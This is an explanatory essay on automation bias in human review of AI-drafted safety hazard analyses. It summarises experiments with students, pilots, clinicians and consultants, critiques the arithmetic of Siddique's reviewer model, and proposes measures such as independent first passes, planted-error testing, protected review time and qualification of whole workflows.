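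The aid still raised the average score over all 100 events from 83.7 to 88.7. That trade-off would be acceptable in invoice processing, but it is harder to accept in certification because the new mistakes occur in cases the aid has already got wrong, where the person may be the last safeguard.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Working with a partner made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Telling students during training that they must verify every instruction did not help significantly. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they overlooked. This is discouraging for reviewers of hazard analyses, who most need to notice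 what an analysis leaves out.

Professional pilots make similar mistakes. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) summarises simulator research in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that were not there. A reviewer who sincerely says that the evidence supported the AI's conclusion may therefore not have checked that evidence.

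### Doctors and consultants

Most controlled experiments on computer advice come from medicine. Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, cites them to warn nuclear regulators. In a randomised study across 13 American states, clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Advice from an accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. If the accurate model adds only 2.9 points, clinicians must receive accurate advice about four times as often as biased advice to benefit on average.

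Explanations did not restore the clinicians' accuracy. It was 11.3 points below their unaided level when the biased model gave only its answers and 9.1 points below when it also gave reasons, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, trainee doctors interpreted 57% of electrocardiograms correctly by themselves, but only 48% when researchers gave them deliberately wrong computer readings.

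Good advice can help a lot. In a randomised trial, advice from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy in assessing a chest pain scenario from 47% to 65% when the patient belonged to one demographic group, and from 63% to 80% when the patient belonged to another. But a reviewer seldom knows whether the advice is good.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues found the same split in office work in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with 758 management consultants. AI improved the consultants' performance on tasks within its abilities, but on a task outside them, consultants who used AI did 19 percentage points worse than those who worked without it. The title's "jagged frontier" is the boundary between the two kinds of task, which is hard to see because tasks that look equally difficult to a person may fall on either side. Hazard analysis probably includes both kinds of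 task, because models suggest plausible hazards quite well but rate their severity badly.

### How far this applies to engineers

Students and paid volunteers may have little reason to check anything, and some evidence supports this. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts do tasks that fitted their jobs. A few others also had experts do realistic work, and found much weaker bias.

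So an experienced safety engineer reviewing a familiar type of system will probably do better than Skitka's students. But the clinicians in the 13-state study were also experts on their own subject, and the biased model still misled them. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions if they viewed AI favourably or if a correction took extra work. Correcting a wrong entry in a safety case can take days of calculation.

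Reviews of reactors or aircraft take months, whereas most of these experiments gave people minutes or less. Stein thinks the slower pace helps, since reviewers have time to reason, must write down their reasons, and pass their work to others who can catch what they missed. The slower pace also brings dangers that a short experiment cannot measure. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 AI summaries gradually stops opening the documents behind them. Colleagues each assume that somebody else has checked, and the staff lose practice at doing the work themselves. An aid that is right 95% of the time could therefore do the most harm after two years of working well, when people are less likely to catch its errors.

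### Siddique's model

If a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI system finds 70%, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that an AI assistant can be valuable even if it overlooks almost a third of hazards. The paper concedes that the gain depends on whether the person acts on the AI's prompts. The calculation also assumes that the person still finds 80% after reading the AI's list.

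Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, tries to calculate what happens when that assumption fails. Siddique, an independent researcher in Ottawa, describes four ways in which an AI draft narrows a reviewer's search and gives each a number:

- The draft frames what counts as a hazard. If an AI analysis of a care robot is all about collisions and broken parts, the reviewer is less likely to think of how someone with dementia might react to the robot. Siddique assumes that 80% of the hazards remain within the reviewer's reach.
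- Reviewers spend most of their effort checking what the AI found, because that work has a clear end. This leaves 30% for finding what it missed.
- Reviewers doubt themselves when they think of a hazard that the AI did not list, and keep only 70% of these.
- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule, leaving 60% of the usual time.

Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.1008, so the reviewer keeps about a tenth of the normal ability to find hazards that are missing from the draft. Let h be the share of hazards a person finds alone, a the share the AI finds, and m this product. If the AI writes the draft and one person reviews it, the share they find together is

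Q = a + (1 − a) × m × h

Siddique uses a detection rate of 0.85 for a person working without AI (h) and 0.65 for the AI (a). Out of 100 hazards, the AI finds 65. A person working normally would find about 30 of the other 35, but the person reviewing the AI's draft finds three. The total is 68, 17 fewer than the person would have found without AI. Most of the loss comes from how reviewers divide their effort. Framing alone would reduce the ideal result from 95% to 89%, and adding the shortage of effort for new hazards reduces it to 72%.

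The model compares this with three other ways of dividing the work. In one, several people and the AI analyse the system separately, and a lead analyst combines their lists. Siddique's formula for k people is

Q = 1 − rb − (1 − r)(1 − h)ᵏ(1 − a)

where r = 0.3 expresses how far their mistakes are linked and b = 0.4 is the chance of a shared blind spot. With three people, this gives 88%.

In another arrangement, people do all the safety reasoning and the AI only formats documents, fills in templates and looks up clauses in standards. The danger is that a piece of reasoning slips into the clerical work, for example when the AI merges two table rows that describe different hazards. Siddique assumes that such slips have a 3% chance of occurring and affect half the hazards, so

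Q = 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) = 0.84

In the last arrangement, the person completes an analysis before seeing anything from the AI, and the AI then looks for gaps. The formula is

Q = h + (1 − h) × p × (1 − c) × a

Here p = 0.7 is the share of the AI's valid suggestions that the person accepts, and c = 0.3 is how far the person's list constrains the AI's search. The result is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 90%.

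### Does the model hold up?

Siddique acknowledges that these parameters are all illustrative rather than measured, and asks for experiments in which safety engineers would work under each arrangement. Some of the results also have problems that measuring the parameters would not fix.

One is a mistake in the arithmetic. Siddique works out how good the AI must be before reviewing its draft is at least as good as having the person work alone:

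a ≥ h(1 − m) / (1 − mh)

With the same numbers, the threshold is 0.85 × 0.8992 / 0.9143, or about 0.84, but the paper gives 0.74. An AI that found 74% of hazards would bring the total to only 76%, short of 85%. The correct threshold strengthens Siddique's case, because when the reviewer adds so little, the AI must be nearly as good as the person.

The 88% for independent analysis is less impressive than it looks, because it is the score for three analysts and an AI system, and the paper compares it with the score for one person. The same formula gives three analysts 87.8% without the AI, so the AI adds almost nothing. It gives one analyst and the AI 84%, which is lower than the 85% the analyst supposedly finds alone. That cannot be right, because adding the AI's findings to the analyst's does not remove any. The formula subtracts shared blind spots from the team's score but not from the lone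 analyst's. With the same deduction, the analyst's score falls to about 78%, and the AI then adds nearly seven points. Independent work with AI may well help a small team, but the paper's comparison does not show how much.

The formula for the person-first result leaves out schedule pressure, although Siddique writes that it affects the person's first pass. For independent analysis, Siddique suggests that people would keep about 85% of their time. Applying the same figure here reduces the person's share from 85% to 72%, and the combined result from 90% to 81%. That is worse than one person working without schedule pressure, but nine points better than one person under the same pressure.

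The 68% for reviewing an AI draft already includes a much larger time cut, so the paper's headline comparison gives one arrangement full time and the other 60%. The fair comparison gives each the same time:

| Time left for the person | Person alone | AI drafts, person reviews | Person first, then AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 70% | 90% |
| 85% | 72% | 69% | 81% |
| 60% | 51% | 68% | 67% |

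When people have their full time, having the person work first is 20 points better than having the AI draft first. With 60% of the time, the two arrangements are about equal, and both are better than the person alone. On this model, a company that has already decided to cut the hours by 40% would be right to let the AI draft, but it would get a far worse analysis than it used to.

The result depends most on how much a reviewer still notices. For the AI-drafted analysis to match the person alone, the reviewer would have to find 57% of the hazards the AI missed. Based on Siddique's numbers, the reviewer would find about 9%. Skitka's students did much better, noticing 59% of the events that the aid did not announce. Students who had no aid noticed 97%, so those with the aid kept about 61% of their normal ability. A reviewer who kept the same share would bring the total to 83%, slightly below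 85%. Real reviewers may do worse than the students, because a gauge needle in the red zone is easier to notice than a hazard that nobody has written down. But the 68% is close to a worst case, and nobody should quote it as a finding.

Stronger AI would also change the ranking. If Siddique's other numbers stay the same, letting the AI draft becomes the better arrangement once it finds about 91% of hazards, partly because in the person-first formula the engineer rejects 30% of the AI's valid suggestions however good the AI is. Siddique's model also counts every hazard equally, although one missed hazard can matter more than 50 trivial ones.

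The reasoning about order and time still holds. Whatever the true parameters are, the AI's framing cannot make engineers miss hazards in an analysis they finish before opening the AI's version. That advantage disappears if the company then cuts the time they need to do their own analysis first.

### Making review effective

Having people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's has the best experimental support of any measure. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for security flaws in code, summarises research showing that this reduces over-reliance. The eight practitioners in Viger's study also found AI-generated doubts most useful after they had done a first pass themselves.

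For the four digital feedwater controllers, an engineer would list every way several valves could open together, sign and date the list, and only then open the AI's list. The engineer should keep the signed version unchanged, because forming an opinion first does not fully protect against being swayed by the AI. In the medical studies Stein reviews, clinicians who had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Running the AI on the design documents alone, without the engineer's list, also helps. In Siddique's formula, this sets c to zero and raises the result from 90% to 92%.

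To limit the extra work, Stein would require an independent first assessment only for conclusions important to safety. This seems right, since details such as appendix numbering don't need one.

Reminders take less effort, but the evidence for them is poor. The hazard-analysis program that Tetteh and colleagues built displays a question after each section about whether anything is missing or wrong, and a warning that it may have missed hazards in a particular area. These prompts are more specific than the word "Verify", which had no effect on Skitka's students, so they could work better. But they could also direct the engineer towards gaps the model can flag as possible and away from the ones it can't.

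#### Planting errors

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by inserting known errors into drafts without telling them where. Stein recommends regular blind tests and suggests treating a falling detection rate as an early sign that reviewers have come to rely on the AI. The usual measures of AI performance would not reveal this, because the AI could stay just as accurate while reviewers stopped checking its drafts.

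The test has to include omissions. Skitka's training on automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other, so a reviewer who spots wrong numbers may still be poor at noticing a missing hazard. To test this, someone removes ten real hazards from a finished analysis, gives it to a reviewer who has not seen the original, and counts how many the reviewer restores. A company can then check its reviewers against the 57% threshold. If they restore only two or three of the ten, they should not start from the AI's draft.

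Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so companies need to pool results over many reviews. They also need a strict record of the errors they planted, and should plant them only in copies of the safety case, since a deliberate error that reached the real one would be a hazard. Airlines have a related practice in training. According to Stein, exercises in which the automation actually fails reduce over-reliance more than warnings that it might.

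#### Protecting the time

Siddique describes a manager who sees the AI finish a draft in minutes and cuts the time for analysis from 40 hours to 24. The analysis gets worse, but the document looks the same, so the manager cuts the time again. Some vendors already advertise reductions of 60% to 80% in certification effort, and Dave projects savings in the same range for nuclear reviews.

In the experiment with 2,784 people, participants let more errors through when corrections took work, which indirectly supports protecting reviewers' hours. Siddique's model suggests that if the person works first, the company can cut that first pass by only about 8% before the person and the AI together find less than the person would have found alone with full time. The exact figure depends on the assumed parameters, but it is far below the advertised savings, so a company should set the hours for the first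 pass before anyone runs the AI and record the hours actually worked. The savings would have to come from other tasks, such as formatting, searching and cross-referencing.

#### Recording what came from AI

Siddique points out that a hazard table engineers worked out themselves can look identical to one that an AI system wrote and engineers only tidied up. An independent assessor cannot tell them apart without a record of where each entry came from. The record should show the model and version, whether an engineer had already listed the hazard, and what the engineer changed.

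No experiment in this literature shows that such records make reviewers catch more errors, but they can help a company find related errors once it has discovered one. If a company learns that one version of a model confuses safety limits with operating ranges, it can use the records to find and check every claim that version wrote. Stein makes a similar point about linking each AI finding to the requirement, document or fact behind it, because reviewers who look at conclusions one at a time may not notice that they all contain the same mistake.

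Links to sources can also help during the review itself. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem, but can otherwise increase it. A reviewer can easily check a leak limit by following a link to the page that gives it. If the AI instead writes three fluent paragraphs on why the limit is adequate, checking is still hard, and the reviewer may feel they understand more than they do. The same paper cites work on language models in which people who received fluent help felt they understood a great deal but had learned the least.

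#### Being able to refuse

Giving reviewers responsibility improves their checking less than people might expect. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Still, the study suggests that requiring another signature is unlikely to improve checking much.

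Stein wants one named person to be accountable for each judgement and organisations to protect reviewers who disagree with the AI. Without this protection, a formal right to refuse has little effect, as the pressure on Boeing's engineers during the 737 MAX programme showed. Reviewers would also record their doubts, the alternatives they considered and where they disagreed with the AI.

A reviewer who rejects an AI's draft also needs another way to do the analysis. There may be none if the only people who could do it by hand have retired, or the old calculation software no longer runs. Stein therefore recommends doing selected reviews without AI on a regular schedule, and keeping the data, tools and procedures they require. These exercises would also show how well reviewers perform without AI, which a company has to know before it can say whether AI has helped them.

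In Iraq in 2003, operators of American Patriot missile batteries fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after the system classified the friendly aircraft as threats. Three people died. A person was formally in control each time, but the later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the system, and traced that trust more to training and organisational culture than to the individual crews.

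### Qualifying the workflow instead of the tool

Existing rules assess software tools by whether their output is correct and, if not, whether somebody will catch the errors. Siddique argues that this misses the most dangerous case, in which an AI system lists 65 of 100 real hazards and the engineer who reads the list stops looking for the rest. The system has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, since every entry is right. Siddique therefore proposes to qualify the whole workflow, including the people, the AI, the order of work and the time involved. Siddique also criticises the draft annex on AI tools in ISO/IEC TS 22440, saying it does not account for how AI output affects a reviewer's thinking.

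An assessor would ask which arrangement produced each part of the analysis. If the AI wrote first, the company would have to show that the AI passes the break-even threshold on comparable work. The assessor would also ask how many of the listed hazards the AI wrote and people only lightly edited, because an analysis made mostly of these is about as good as one the AI wrote alone.

Siddique leaves the test to later research, but the nuclear industry has a useful precedent. American plants inspect important welds with ultrasound, and a technician can easily overlook a crack in the signal. The technicians, their equipment and their procedure therefore have to pass a blind test on metal samples with known cracks. A procedure that causes technicians to miss cracks is not approved, even if the instrument detects them.

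A company could qualify an AI-assisted hazard analysis in much the same way. It would fix the model version, the documents the model reads, the engineers' qualifications, the hours for their first pass, when they see the AI's list, and who reconciles it with their own. Some teams would then work with the AI and others without it, analysing unpublished designs that experts had already studied at length for hazards. The company would have to show that the teams with AI found at least as many hazards as the teams without it.

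Such a test could detect a large harm more easily than a small benefit. To detect a fall from 85% to 68%, a company would need roughly 100 known hazards for each arrangement. Detecting a rise from 85% to 90% would take about 700, which few companies could assemble alone. Siddique suggests that companies pool anonymous measurements from their own workflows, which would help if they were willing to publish bad results.

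A one-off trial would also overstate how well engineers catch errors, because they look harder when they know someone is testing them. It would not show habits formed over two years, and measuring those would require planting errors in everyday work. Staff also leave, and a new team may not perform like the one that passed. Finally, experts can build the test only from hazards they know, so it would leave out any they haven't identified.

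No authority has yet adopted workflow qualification for AI-assisted hazard analysis. It would cost more than the present rules, which give full credit for a review without measuring how well it works. The extra cost is easiest to justify for the most dangerous systems. Qualification would also put review time under change control, so a manager who wanted to cut the first pass from 40 hours to 24 would have to retest the process before relying on the result.
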